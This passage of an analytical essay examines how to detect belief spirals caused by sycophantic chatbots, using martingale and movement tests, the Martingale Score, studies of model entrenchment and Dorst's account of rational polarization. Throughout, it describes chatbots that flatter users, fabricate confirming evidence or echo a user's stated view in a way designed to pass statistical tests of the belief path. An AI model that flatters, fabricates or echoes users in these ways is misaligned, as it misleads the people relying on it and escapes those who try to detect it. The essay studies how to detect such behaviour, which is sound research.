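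The movement test also requires credences in a definite claim. If the owner instead reported estimates of the letter's auction price, no sequence of estimates would count against her. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such sequence, however erratic, could be a likely result of rational learning from some source of evidence. Credences must lie between 0 and 1, which provides a scale for judging whether a change is large.

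### What a failed test means

*Martingale Score* calls the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality and cites Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021) in support. But Molavi proves that the property characterises Bayesian updating only if people have correct beliefs about how likely they are to receive each piece of evidence. He concludes, as *Misspecified Bayesianism* does, that without this condition almost any pattern of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule.

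He gives an example in which everyone starts with a credence of 0.5. A quarter of them rise to 0.8 and the rest become certain. The average rises to 0.95, so the martingale property fails badly. Yet they could all have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They might have thought there was a 44 percent chance of seeing evidence that would refute the claim, and none saw it.

The naive user is in much the same position, because she expects contradictions that the fabricating sycophant never offers. If she fails the martingale test, the cause is her mistaken view of her adviser. That view is also what causes spirals, so the test is useful for detecting them. Atwell and colleagues' consistency test would miss the mistake, but a martingale test can catch it by comparing her assumptions with what happens.

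Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, point out that people with incorrect priors can also violate the martingale property, even if they are Bayesian. Suppose that people are underconfident in their hunches, so that claims they believe with credence 0.6 are true 80 percent of the time. An impartial bot would then raise their average credence to 0.608, half the rise that a fully sycophantic bot causes. An observer might mistake this correction for flattery.

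The movement test seems less prone to this problem. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 0.6 when the correct credence was 0.5, but who reasoned well from there. With 100 records of changing beliefs, the movement test rejected the hypothesis that these people were rational 6 percent of the time, just above its preset false alarm rate of 5 percent. A test for average drift in one direction rejected it 52 percent of the time.

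### The Martingale Score

The Martingale Score, published in December 2025, combines many questions into one number. It comes from fitting a straight line to pairs of credences:

change in credence = a + M × starting credence

The score is the slope M, which should be zero on average if the martingale property holds. A positive score means higher starting credences tend to go with larger rises or smaller falls, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. For users of the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot, the average change per reply is −0.015 at a credence of 0.4 and +0.015 at 0.6, so the slope between those points is about 0.15. The slope would be lower in a sample with many nearly certain users, because their credences have little room to move.

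*Martingale Score* applies the measure to language models reasoning by themselves. The researchers used GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not describe current ones. The questions came from three domains:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket
- opinions that people had posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView to invite counterarguments
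- decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

In half of the tests, the models used chain-of-thought reasoning, working through the question in writing before answering. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed. The score was positive in 51 of these 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions. All three exceptions came from paper review tests in which the researchers had told the model to stick to its initial view. It is odd that negative scores appeared only there, since the researchers had designed that instruction to increase entrenchment.

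Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Having a model debate a copy of itself worked better for forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. But it didn't solve the problem in paper review, where every debate score was positive and one reached 0.25.

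With chain-of-thought reasoning, the average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Every model scored higher on the opinions than on the forecasts under the same instructions. So entrenchment was worst on the questions that are hardest to check. This might be because nobody can correct the model on such questions, but the Reddit posts also differ in other ways. For example, people wrote them to defend a strongly held view.

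To find out whether entrenchment harms accuracy, the researchers compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Forecasts with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a Martingale Score of 0.04 did worse. The researchers say they demonstrated a causal effect, but their main evidence is a correlation across models and instructions. Some models could be both more entrenched and worse at forecasting for other reasons.

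For paper review, the evidence is unclear. One passage reports that higher scores went with lower accuracy in every setting, but the limitations section says this link was not shown for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of truth. The case for using the score on open questions depends on its tracking accuracy where people can check the answers, and so far it clearly does so only in forecasting.

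These experiments involved no user and no new evidence, so the models were reinforcing their own opinions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *From Drift to Coherence*, where a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model never received new information, so a steady average credence doesn't by itself show learning.

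### When new data arrives

In September 2026, Akke, Yang and colleagues applied both tests to AI agents that did receive new evidence (*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*). The agents chose batches of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals to try, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. They estimated beliefs from the agents' written reasoning and, separately, from the experiments the agents chose.

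The results were the reverse of those in *Martingale Score*. The agents' Martingale Scores were negative and their beliefs moved too much, both signs of overreaction to new data. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as they did on average later. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels, and when they disguised the task as one unrelated to chemistry.

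So entrenchment is not a fixed trait of language models. The models in the earlier study had only their own opinions, whereas these agents had new results and gave them too much weight. A chatbot gets something new with every message, so it may be more like the agents. If it overreacts to the user's opinion in the same way, it will echo that opinion, and the user's beliefs could become entrenched because the chatbot's are not. Akke and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it would fit with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's view of deference as a general habit of revising answers.

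### Why one conversation is not enough

At a credence of 0.6, the impartial bot reports a match 52 percent of the time on average, and the fully sycophantic, fabricating one does so 60 percent of the time. An observer who sees only one reply in each conversation would need about 300 independent conversations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, or about 1,200 if the bot flatters the user only half the time.

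Longer records make bias easier to detect. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who received up to 100 pieces of evidence and had a moderate confirmation bias, raising their existing odds to the power of 1.2 at each step. The movement test detected the bias 38 percent of the time with 10 such records, 76 percent with 30 and nearly always with 100. Milder errors were harder to detect. When the simulated people gave new evidence somewhat too little weight, raising its likelihood ratio to the power of 0.85, the test detected the error only 63 percent of the time with 100 records.

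Their statistical test relies on an approximation that can fail when beliefs have barely moved, so they suggest using it only if total movement across all the records is at least 3. Twelve complete conversations with an honest adviser would typically provide that much movement if the users start at 0.5 and end up certain. It would take about 41 conversations with the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot, because a spiral involves so little movement.

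A single long conversation can sometimes be informative. If the owner of the letter starts at 0.5 and hears twelve matches in a row, she should start to doubt her assumptions, because they imply about a 1 in 900 chance of such a run. But she can make this calculation only because the simulation specifies how often an honest adviser would disagree, and in a real conversation nobody knows that.

Without that knowledge, even a long, steady rise in confidence could be rational. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. Every day without a gaffe makes an observer slightly more confident that he will win. If he never makes one, her confidence rises to certainty in tiny steps and never falls. The letter's owner could have the same experience if an honest chatbot were ruling out rival authors one by one.

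In a single record, too much movement is easier to detect than too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 0.5 and reasons correctly has less than a 5 percent chance of accumulating more than about 2.07 of movement. Four swings between 10 and 90 percent would exceed that. But the sign of a spiral is too little movement, and they also prove that no amount of movement in a single record is too small to be rational.

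Even with plenty of data, passing these tests doesn't rule out a spiral, since some echoes leave no trace in the belief path.

### Noise can hide a spiral

People don't report their credences exactly. Someone might say 65 percent one minute and 70 the next without having learned anything. If these errors average zero and are independent, they add twice their variance to the movement at each step. Errors with a standard deviation of four percentage points add about 0.003, which is enough to cancel the shortage of movement that the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot causes at a credence of 0.6. A spiralling user could therefore look like a learner. Rounding usually matters less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5 percent made almost no difference, though rounding to the nearest 10 percent inflated movement by about 9 percent.

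Noise biases the Martingale Score too. If a user happens to report a credence that is too high, her next report will probably be lower, so high starting credences will tend to precede falls. Akke and colleagues show that for a perfectly rational person the expected score is then

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the errors and V is the variance of the true credences in the sample. Their correction replaces the starting credence in the calculation with the one reported a step earlier, whose error has no connection with the errors in the change. They tested this on a simulated rational agent with noisy reports. The uncorrected score was −0.035, which would have looked like overreaction, and the corrected score was 0.002.

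The correction for noise in the movement test may be less reliable for spirals. It estimates the noise from how often one change in belief reverses the previous one, because a random error produces a move and then a move back. In a spiral, successive changes tend to go in the same direction, so the correction would underestimate the noise and remove too little of it, and part of the spiral would stay hidden.

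Independent errors push the score downward, so they can't explain the positive scores in *Martingale Score*, even though the researchers didn't correct for noise. But the scores could be positive because the model that estimated the credences treated longer arguments as a sign of greater confidence. The estimates would then have shown entrenchment whether or not the reasoning model's credences had changed. They correlated well with those of two human raters, at 0.88 and 0.72, but the raters read the same text and might have made the same mistake.

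### Tests on people

Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to 3,408 volunteers who made forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their gains in certainty justified. Noise alone would explain this only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a credence of 0.5, which the researchers consider implausible. Brown and Chan studied a survey that asked Americans about the best job offer they might receive in the next four months, and found that movement was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

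So people without a chatbot already seem to change their minds too much, at least on these topics. This complicates tests for spirals, because a sycophantic chatbot reduces movement relative to certainty. Someone whose beliefs normally move 20 percent too much could end up with the two in balance and appear perfectly rational. A study of chatbot users should therefore compare them with similar people who have an impartial adviser or none, and not only with the Bayesian ideal.

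It is unclear whether anyone has applied either test to people talking with chatbots. *Martingale Score* leaves systems that combine humans and AI to future work, and the agents that Akke and colleagues studied had no human user. An experiment would be fairly simple to run, but it would have to ask for a credence after every reply. Asking only before and after the conversation would make the movement test useless for anyone who started at 0.5. The change from 0.5 to q, squared, always equals the reduction in uncertainty:

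(q − 0.5)² = 0.25 − q(1 − q)

So a person who went from undecided to 99 percent sure would pass, however she got there.

The letter's owner can't use these tests on her one conversation, but she could record her credences across many questions. Excess movement seems to be a fairly stable personal trait. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. If she knew how much her beliefs usually moved when she consulted books or colleagues, she could check whether they moved less for the same gain in certainty when she consulted a chatbot.

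## Can beliefs move predictably and still be rational?

Suppose the letter's owner keeps these records and finds that her beliefs drift toward whatever she already thinks. Before she blames the chatbot, she needs to know whether the beliefs of someone who was really learning could drift the same way.

### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. The supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and the opponents became less convinced. Many psychologists considered this clearly irrational. But *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can also move further apart after seeing the same evidence, if their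 background beliefs differ.

In one of their models, a study's result depends on whether the death penalty works and on what most experts think. If the experts are right, a study has a 90 percent chance of getting the right answer. If they are wrong, their bias makes either result equally likely. Alice and Bob agree on all this, but each thinks most experts probably disagree with them. Alice's credence that the death penalty works is 0.8, and her credence that most experts believe it works is 0.2. Bob's credences are 0.2 and 0.8.

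They both read one study on each side. The probability of that pair of results is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, if the experts are wrong, and 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, if they are right. So the conflict suggests that the experts are wrong, which Alice and Bob each take as a sign that they themselves are right. For Alice, the probability of the two results is

if it works: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218

if it doesn't: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

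Her likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her credence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob's likelihood ratio is the reciprocal of hers, so his credence falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

Two rational people can't move apart after seeing the same evidence if they disagree only about the hypothesis, because they would then agree on which way the evidence points. Jern and colleagues prove that, in networks of three variables, some other factor has to influence the evidence other than through the hypothesis. When they filled in such networks with random probabilities, the two people moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of cases. The divergence may not last. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) proves that, under one definition of polarization, Bayesians can polarize after a single signal but not in the limit.

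Jern and colleagues also tested 417 people on a made-up medical case with two contradictory test results. Participants all saw the same chart of how common four diseases were and judged which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to. The researchers varied what the tests showed. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare disease in the opposite class. The result pointing to the rare disease was probably wrong, so the contradiction should have made people more certain of their first diagnosis. Among participants who first had to choose which test was more likely to be right, it did so for 43 percent, compared with 22 percent in a control condition where the tests indicated only a class. So people took some account of how common the diseases were, but fewer than half responded to this contradiction as they should under the model.

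People's beliefs can also diverge because they trust sources differently. Suppose the letter's owner and her brother both start with a credence of 0.5 that the politician wrote the letter. The chatbot says that he did, and an archivist says that he didn't. Both siblings assume that a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. The owner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the chatbot is reliable and a 20 percent chance that the archivist is, while her brother thinks the reverse. For each sibling, the more trusted source's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of what it says, and the other's has a ratio of 1.5. Her credence rises to 0.73 and his falls to 0.27, although neither started with an opinion to defend.

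### Who can predict the change?

These examples all obey the martingale property. Before Alice reads the studies, she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they will conflict, which would move her to 0.88, a 30 percent chance that both will support her view, moving her to 0.96, and a 30 percent chance that both will go against it, moving her to 0.54. The average is 0.80, where she started. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) makes this point about standard Bayesian models in general. An outsider who knows what evidence is coming can predict that two people will move apart, but the two people can't predict it themselves.

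A researcher is often that outsider. If she deliberately gives everyone one study on each side, Alice's credence goes up by 0.077 and Bob's goes down by the same amount. The Martingale Score for the pair is about 0.26, far above the averages of 0.04 to 0.10 for language models reasoning alone. Alice and Bob's only mistake is assuming that they were seeing an ordinary sample of studies. Choosing only controversial questions could produce a similar result, because the evidence on those is more likely to be mixed. For a fair test, researchers have to sample questions without regard to how the evidence turned out.

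### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Dorst defends the stronger claim that a rational person can predict which way her own opinion will change. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no view on a dispute about language, but most students at Oxford took one side and most at Harvard took the other. Once he had chosen a school, he could therefore predict which way his opinion would go, even though his choice was no evidence about which side was right.

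This kind of drift can be invisible if we look at one belief at a time. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, imagines a student called Nathan who is undecided about both abortion and guns and sees no connection between them. Nathan knows he will probably adopt one political party's views on both. His expected credence in each claim may not change, but he can expect to become more confident that the two claims are either both true or both false. In the example, that credence goes from 50 percent to an expected 56 percent or more. (Nathan could avoid this by treating the claims as linked from the start, but Dorst argues that a more general version of the problem would remain.)

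Dorst's explanation is ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence where it is uncertain what the rational response is. *Why Rational People Polarize* gives the example of someone who flips a coin, looks at it and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." This could be a hint or a trick, so it is hard to know whether it should make you more or less confident in heads, or by how much.

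Ambiguity leads to drift when evidence for one side is easier to recognise than evidence for the other. Dorst illustrates this with word puzzles. Haley sees a string of letters with some blanks, such as P_A_ET, and has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits. A fair coin flip decided whether one does. If she thinks of "planet", she knows she should be certain. If she thinks of nothing, there may be no word, or she may be missing an obvious one, so she doesn't know how confident to be.

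Dorst's model assumes that when a string has a solution, she finds it half the time. It also assumes that strings with a solution look slightly more like words, and that she can respond to this without being sure she has noticed it. The table shows her credence that there is a word, first if she is a standard Bayesian who learns only whether she found one, and then in his model.

| Situation | Probability | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's model |
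|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The standard Bayesian's average stays at 0.50, but Haley's rises to 0.58. She can foresee this rise before she sees the puzzle.

### When is a predictable change an improvement?

Dorst uses a condition called the value of evidence to distinguish Haley from someone who just believes what she likes. An update meets this condition if, before the evidence arrives, the person would rather leave every decision to her later self than make it now. Under natural assumptions, this is equivalent to expecting her later self to be at least as accurate on every question as she is now.

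Haley's update meets this condition. If she stays at 0.5, her expected squared error about whether there is a word is 0.25. Updating reduces the error to 0.167 for the standard Bayesian and to 0.083 for Haley, because her credence is more accurate when there is a word she fails to find. Her credence moves toward the truth in every row of the table. It rises on average only because it moves further when there is a word than when there isn't.

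Dorst proves that without ambiguity, every update that meets the condition obeys the martingale property. With ambiguity, such an update can drift.

An average drift of eight percentage points per puzzle can produce near-certainty about a larger question. Suppose Haley does 100 of these puzzles, each with its own coin, and there is a word whenever the coin lands heads. At first she is 46 percent sure that more than half will land heads. If her average credence in heads rises to 0.58, she will end up about 97 percent sure of it, which she could also have predicted.

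But this long-run result requires a weaker condition. If Haley fully values her final opinion and expects with 90 percent probability to end up at least 90 percent confident, she must already be at least 81 percent confident. So fully valuing her final opinion rules out a predictable move from indecision to near-certainty. Dorst instead requires only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the question she cares about, and lets her forget the letters after each puzzle while keeping her credence. Each puzzle then looks worthwhile when she reaches it, although at the outset she would not have wanted to do the whole series.

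The owner of the letter could be in a similar position after forty messages, if she remembers how much each argument convinced her but not the arguments themselves. Unlike Haley, she can reread the transcript.

### The word-puzzle experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant judged four coin tosses. Half of the participants received word puzzles as evidence, as in Haley's case. Some of them saw a solvable puzzle if the coin landed heads and an unsolvable one if it landed tails, and the others saw the reverse. Dorst predicted that those who got solvable puzzles for heads would become too confident in heads, and the others too confident in tails.

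The remaining participants, also split into two groups, saw a marble drawn from an urn that held two. If the coin landed one way, exactly one of the marbles was black, and if it landed the other way, neither was. Drawing a black marble shows how the coin landed, while drawing any other colour is only weak evidence, but it is clear how to respond to either. The experiment can therefore separate the effect of ambiguous evidence from that of weak evidence.

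| Evidence | Average credence in heads, if heads gives the decisive evidence | If tails does |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% |

The gap was 21 points with word puzzles and 6.5 with marbles, a statistically significant difference. So something about the puzzles widened the gap, beyond the weakness of some of the evidence.

The evidence that the participants were rational is less convincing. In Dorst's model, people who fail to find a word should be 67 percent confident that there is one when there is, and 33 percent confident when there isn't. Participants who said they hadn't found one averaged 42 and 39 percent, which was not a significant difference. The difference was significant, at 52 and 45 percent, when he counted everyone less than fully certain as not having found a word, but he had not planned that analysis.

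Dorst also reports that the squared error of the groups' average credences fell from about 0.25 to 0.17, but averaging hides individual mistakes. The means and standard deviations he reports imply that the typical squared error of a single judgment was about 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs drifted predictably, but not that they gained the accuracy that is supposed to justify the drift.

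### Has Haley broken the rules?

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view, which it calls conservation of expected evidence. It argues that Haley should have a prior credence in every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word. If she can notice that a string looks like a word, that is an observation too, and she should include it. On this view, no ambiguity remains once she has done so, and her beliefs can't drift predictably. If they do, she has made an approximation error somewhere.

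Dorst replies that this assumes people can always tell what they have observed. Haley responds to how wordlike the string is, but she can't be certain which signal she received, just as a humble person may not be sure that they are humble. People usually defend Bayesian updating on the grounds that it improves accuracy and protects them from sure losses. He argues that Haley's update does both, so those grounds give no reason to also require perfect introspection.

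A commenter on *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* tried to show that Haley can be exploited. Before the puzzle, a trader buys a ticket from her that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads, at her fair price of 50 cents. After the puzzle, he buys another that pays a dollar if it landed tails, at whatever price she then thinks is fair. In Dorst's model that price averages about 42 cents, so the trader pays about 92 cents on average for a pair of tickets that always pays a dollar.

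This doesn't contradict Dorst's theorem, which covers only bets whose terms are fixed in advance. If the second price is fixed, Haley benefits from letting her later self decide whether to sell. The trader can lose money on a single puzzle, since he pays about $1.17 for the pair when there is no word. But he makes money in the long run just by knowing which way her beliefs drift, and it seems reasonable to count that as a defect in her reasoning.

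The two sides disagree less about what happens to real people. The post accepts that predictable polarization may arise this way in practice, since nobody can keep track of every possible observation. So even if Dorst is wrong about what to call rational, someone whose recorded beliefs drift could be getting honest evidence and becoming more accurate.

### A chatbot that looks for flaws on one side

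Dorst thinks that looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word. If you find a flaw, you know the argument fails, but if you don't, you can't be sure whether the argument is sound or you missed something. People tend to examine arguments against their own views more closely, and he argues that this can be reasonable because they have more practice at finding flaws in those arguments. In his simulation, two groups that were good at finding flaws on opposite sides started with credences of 0.5 and always examined whichever study they expected to teach them more. Their average credences ended at about 0.60 and 0.39.

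A chatbot could do this searching for the user. Suppose the letter's owner has a credence of 0.5 that the politician wrote it when she reads an argument that he can't have. She thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and her credence should be 0.4 if it is sound and 0.6 if it is flawed. She asks the chatbot to look for flaws. The table uses the probabilities from Haley's puzzle for a chatbot that finds half of the real flaws, and compares that chatbot with three alternatives.

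| Chatbot | Average credence afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Finds half of the real flaws | 0.517 | 0.243 |
| Finds every real flaw | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Always claims to find a flaw, and she believes it | 0.600 | 0.260 |

The second and fourth chatbots both push her toward her theory. She can expect the second to make her more accurate, so the value-of-evidence condition can hold, but she can expect the fourth to make her less accurate, so the condition fails. The drift is much larger with the fourth, but many small honest steps could add up to as much.

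The condition can also fail when every flaw the chatbot mentions is real. Suppose she shows it an argument in favour of her theory, and it praises the argument without checking it. If she assumes it mentioned no flaws because it looked and found none, her credence rises to 0.533 and her expected squared error rises slightly, to 0.251.

Dorst's defence of one-sided scrutiny is also weaker for a chatbot than for a person. The owner may be better at finding flaws in opposing arguments because she has spent years answering them. A chatbot presumably has no such history with the letter and could examine both sides about equally well. If it examines only one side, that is probably because she would prefer it to. A very capable chatbot that reported honestly on both sides would reduce the drift by making it clearer whether an argument is flawed.

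Fluent writing may have the opposite effect. Dorst suggests that people usually recognise good arguments more easily than bad ones, so reading arguments for a claim tends to make people believe it. This can still improve accuracy, provided that bad arguments make the reader at least slightly less confident. A chatbot that restates the owner's weakest reasons in polished prose could make them persuasive enough that they no longer lower the owner's confidence.

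### Checking the condition without the answer

An observer can't calculate the errors in the table for a real letter without knowing who wrote it. But the full value-of-evidence condition also limits how often people should become certain. If someone starts with a credence of 0.6, her chance of ending up at 0.99 or higher can be at most 0.6 divided by 0.99, or about 61 percent. With the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a naive user who starts at 0.6 becomes almost certain of the claim about 74 percent of the time. If 60 in 100 such claims are true, at least 14 of the 74 users who become almost certain must be wrong, though the observer can't tell which ones.

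This check requires many conversations and starting credences that are about right on average. It also misses the same bot at a starting credence of 0.5, because the bot makes half of its users certain of the claim and the limit is just over half. And it applies only to the conversation as a whole. Dorst's long series of puzzles fails the full condition even though each step is worthwhile.

Researchers could judge the steps by checking the flaws the chatbot reports instead of the claim itself. If the chatbot says that an opposing argument relies on a misdated shipping record, someone can look up the record without knowing who wrote the letter. Researchers could also plant errors in half of the arguments on each side and measure whether the chatbot helps people tell the flawed arguments from the sound ones. They would also need to count how many arguments it examined on each side, since a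 chatbot that reports only real flaws can still cause drift if it looks for them only in the archivist's case.

To counter this, the owner can decide before she starts to ask the chatbot for the worst flaw in every argument, including her own. That would probably work better than asking it to be objective. Dorst cites experiments in which telling people to be accurate or unbiased did not stop them from favouring their own side, but getting them to examine both sides equally did. He also accepts that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she examined both sides evenly, even though one-sided scrutiny looks better each time.

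## Can a spiral pass every test on the belief path?

Every test so far checks the user's credences for an irregularity, such as a drift toward the side she already favours. But a chatbot can echo her opinion without causing one. A short proof in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows how, although the paper uses it to explain false confidence and doesn't discuss tests of the belief path.

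### An echo that sometimes disagrees

The sycophantic bots that Chandra and colleagues simulated give whichever reply best supports the opinion the user has just stated. The chatbot in this proof never looks at the letter. It instead makes up a reply at random, using the probabilities that would apply if the user's opinion were true. If the letter's owner says that the politician wrote it, the chatbot reports a match with probability 0.6, which is how often the features would match if he had. If she says that he didn't, it reports a match with probability 0.4. Either way, it contradicts her 40 percent of the time.

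Write p(h) for her credence in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the probability of a reply d if h is true and the adviser is honest. Before she hears the reply, her own forecast of d is

p(d) = sum over h of p(d | h) p(h)

If she hears d, Bayes' rule takes her credence in h to p(d | h) p(h) / p(d). She states a hypothesis h\* with probability p(h\*), and the chatbot then gives the reply d with probability p(d | h\*). Her average new credence in h is therefore

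sum over d and h\* of [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] × p(d | h\*) p(h\*)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on h\*, so we can add up the rest over h\* first:

sum over d of [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] × [sum over h\* of p(d | h\*) p(h\*)]

The second bracket is the real probability of the reply d. It is also her forecast p(d), written with h\* in place of h, so it cancels with the p(d) in the first bracket. That leaves

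sum over d of p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

because the probabilities of all the possible replies add up to 1. On average, her credence stays where it was.

For example, when her credence is 0.6, she hears of a match 52 percent of the time, exactly the rate she would expect from an honest adviser.

Each user still becomes certain. The paper's argument assumes that she sticks to one hypothesis. The replies then look just like those she would get if it were true, so Bayes' rule leads her to believe it. If the owner starts at 50 percent confidence, she reaches 99 percent after about 59 rounds on average.

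For a user who chooses her stated opinion afresh in each round, the paper shows only that her belief stays the same on average. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows where her belief ends up. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain it as two ways of drawing a value from a Bayesian's prior. One is to draw the value directly. The other is to generate imaginary data one item at a time from her current predictions and let her update on each item as though it were real. Her estimate eventually settles on one value, and over many repetitions these values have exactly the same distribution as her prior. So the owner still becomes certain, and if she starts at 0.6, there is a 60 percent chance that she becomes certain the politician wrote the letter.

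Her first statement matters much less in this version. If she starts at 0.5, she ends up on the side she first expressed only 52 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot. An early contradiction can move her to the other side, and the chatbot then echoes her new opinion.

Statisticians use this process deliberately. In one example, Fong and colleagues use ten real observations to estimate an unknown average at 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and then generate a thousand imaginary observations from the model's own predictions. In any single run, the apparent uncertainty shrinks to about 0.03, although nothing has been learned. They aren't misled, because they do many runs and find that the final estimates are as spread out as the original uncertainty implied, whereas the letter's owner has only one run.

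### Why her credences can't reveal it

*A Rational Analysis* does not state these conclusions about testing, but its proof implies them. Its chatbot, here called a matched echo, gives each possible reply with exactly the probability the user expects, whatever she has heard so far. If her starting credences are right on average, the record of her credences will therefore have the same distribution as that of someone with an honest adviser. This applies to the Martingale Score, the balance between movement and certainty, the share of users who reach 99 percent, and any other statistic computed from one person's credences.

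*Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes how to test an opinion about a stream of data. The tester picks an event that is improbable under the opinion and rejects the opinion if the event occurs. To keep the chance of rejecting a correct opinion at or below 5 percent, the event must have a probability of at most 5 percent under that opinion. But the matched echo's replies follow the owner's opinion exactly, so the test would also catch the echo at most 5 percent of the time, however long the conversation is.

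Their main results concern a forecaster who knows nothing and announces whatever opinion seems most likely to pass. If he has to choose from a suitably restricted set of opinions, there is a test that an honest expert would probably pass but that he would fail under some possible sequence of events. This works because the events come from a source other than the opinion being tested, whereas in the echo they come from that opinion.

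The table compares advisers when the owner's credence is 0.6. For the impartial bot, it averages over many claims, 60 percent of them true.

| Adviser | Match reported after "he wrote it" | Match reported after "he didn't" | Match reported overall | Average credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0.600 |
| Matched echo | 60% | 40% | 52% | 0.600 |
| Fully sycophantic, fabricating | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.615 |

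The fabricating sycophant gives itself away by agreeing too often. More generally, suppose a bot supports whatever the user has just said with probability r. At a credence c, the chance of a match then differs from her forecast by

(r − 0.6) × (2c − 1)

So the tests on the belief path measure how much more often a chatbot agrees with her than an honest adviser would if she were right, not how much it echoes her. If r is 0.65, an observer who sees one reply per conversation would need nearly 20,000 conversations to detect the drift at a credence of 0.6, compared with about 300 if r is 1.

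The matched echo can even do better on these tests than an honest adviser. Honest evidence raises an underconfident user's average credence, which can look like flattery. With the echo, her average credence stays the same because the replies don't depend on the truth.

The matched echo is both hard to detect and dangerous. If the politician did not write the letter and the owner starts at 0.5, she has about a 50 percent chance of becoming certain that he did. The limit of 1 in 99 doesn't protect her, because it holds only if she has a correct model of where the replies come from. The matched echo's only advantage is that it is slower than the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot, which would take her to 99 percent confidence in one answer or the other in about 17 rounds on average.

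Real chatbots are unlikely to match a user's expectations this precisely. If some replies are echoes and others are honest, a user who counts them all as honest will become overconfident, and the honest ones will then contradict her slightly more often than she expects. Her beliefs will move a little too much. This may be a trace of sycophancy, but an observer could easily mistake it for overreaction.

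### Comparing replies to opposite statements

The table also shows how to detect the matched echo. The chatbot reports a match 60 percent of the time after she says "he wrote it", but only 40 percent of the time after she says "he didn't". At a given credence, an impartial chatbot's replies don't depend on which of the two she said. Chandra and colleagues' informed user relies on the same clue. The test requires a record of what she said and what the chatbot replied, as well as her credences.

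The number of rounds required of each kind, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level, is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent. So she needs about 95 rounds in which she says that the politician wrote the letter and 95 in which she says that he didn't. The fully sycophantic, fabricating bot is much easier to catch, because four rounds of each are enough.

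A user who never varies her stance provides no data for this test. Even a user who does will soon stop, because she states the other view less often as she becomes more certain. If the owner starts at 0.5 and talks to a matched echo forever, she will state the view she ends up rejecting only about 17 times on average. The test needs about 47 such statements, even with unlimited statements of the view she ends up holding. It therefore has to combine several conversations, and it works worst for people who are furthest into a spiral.

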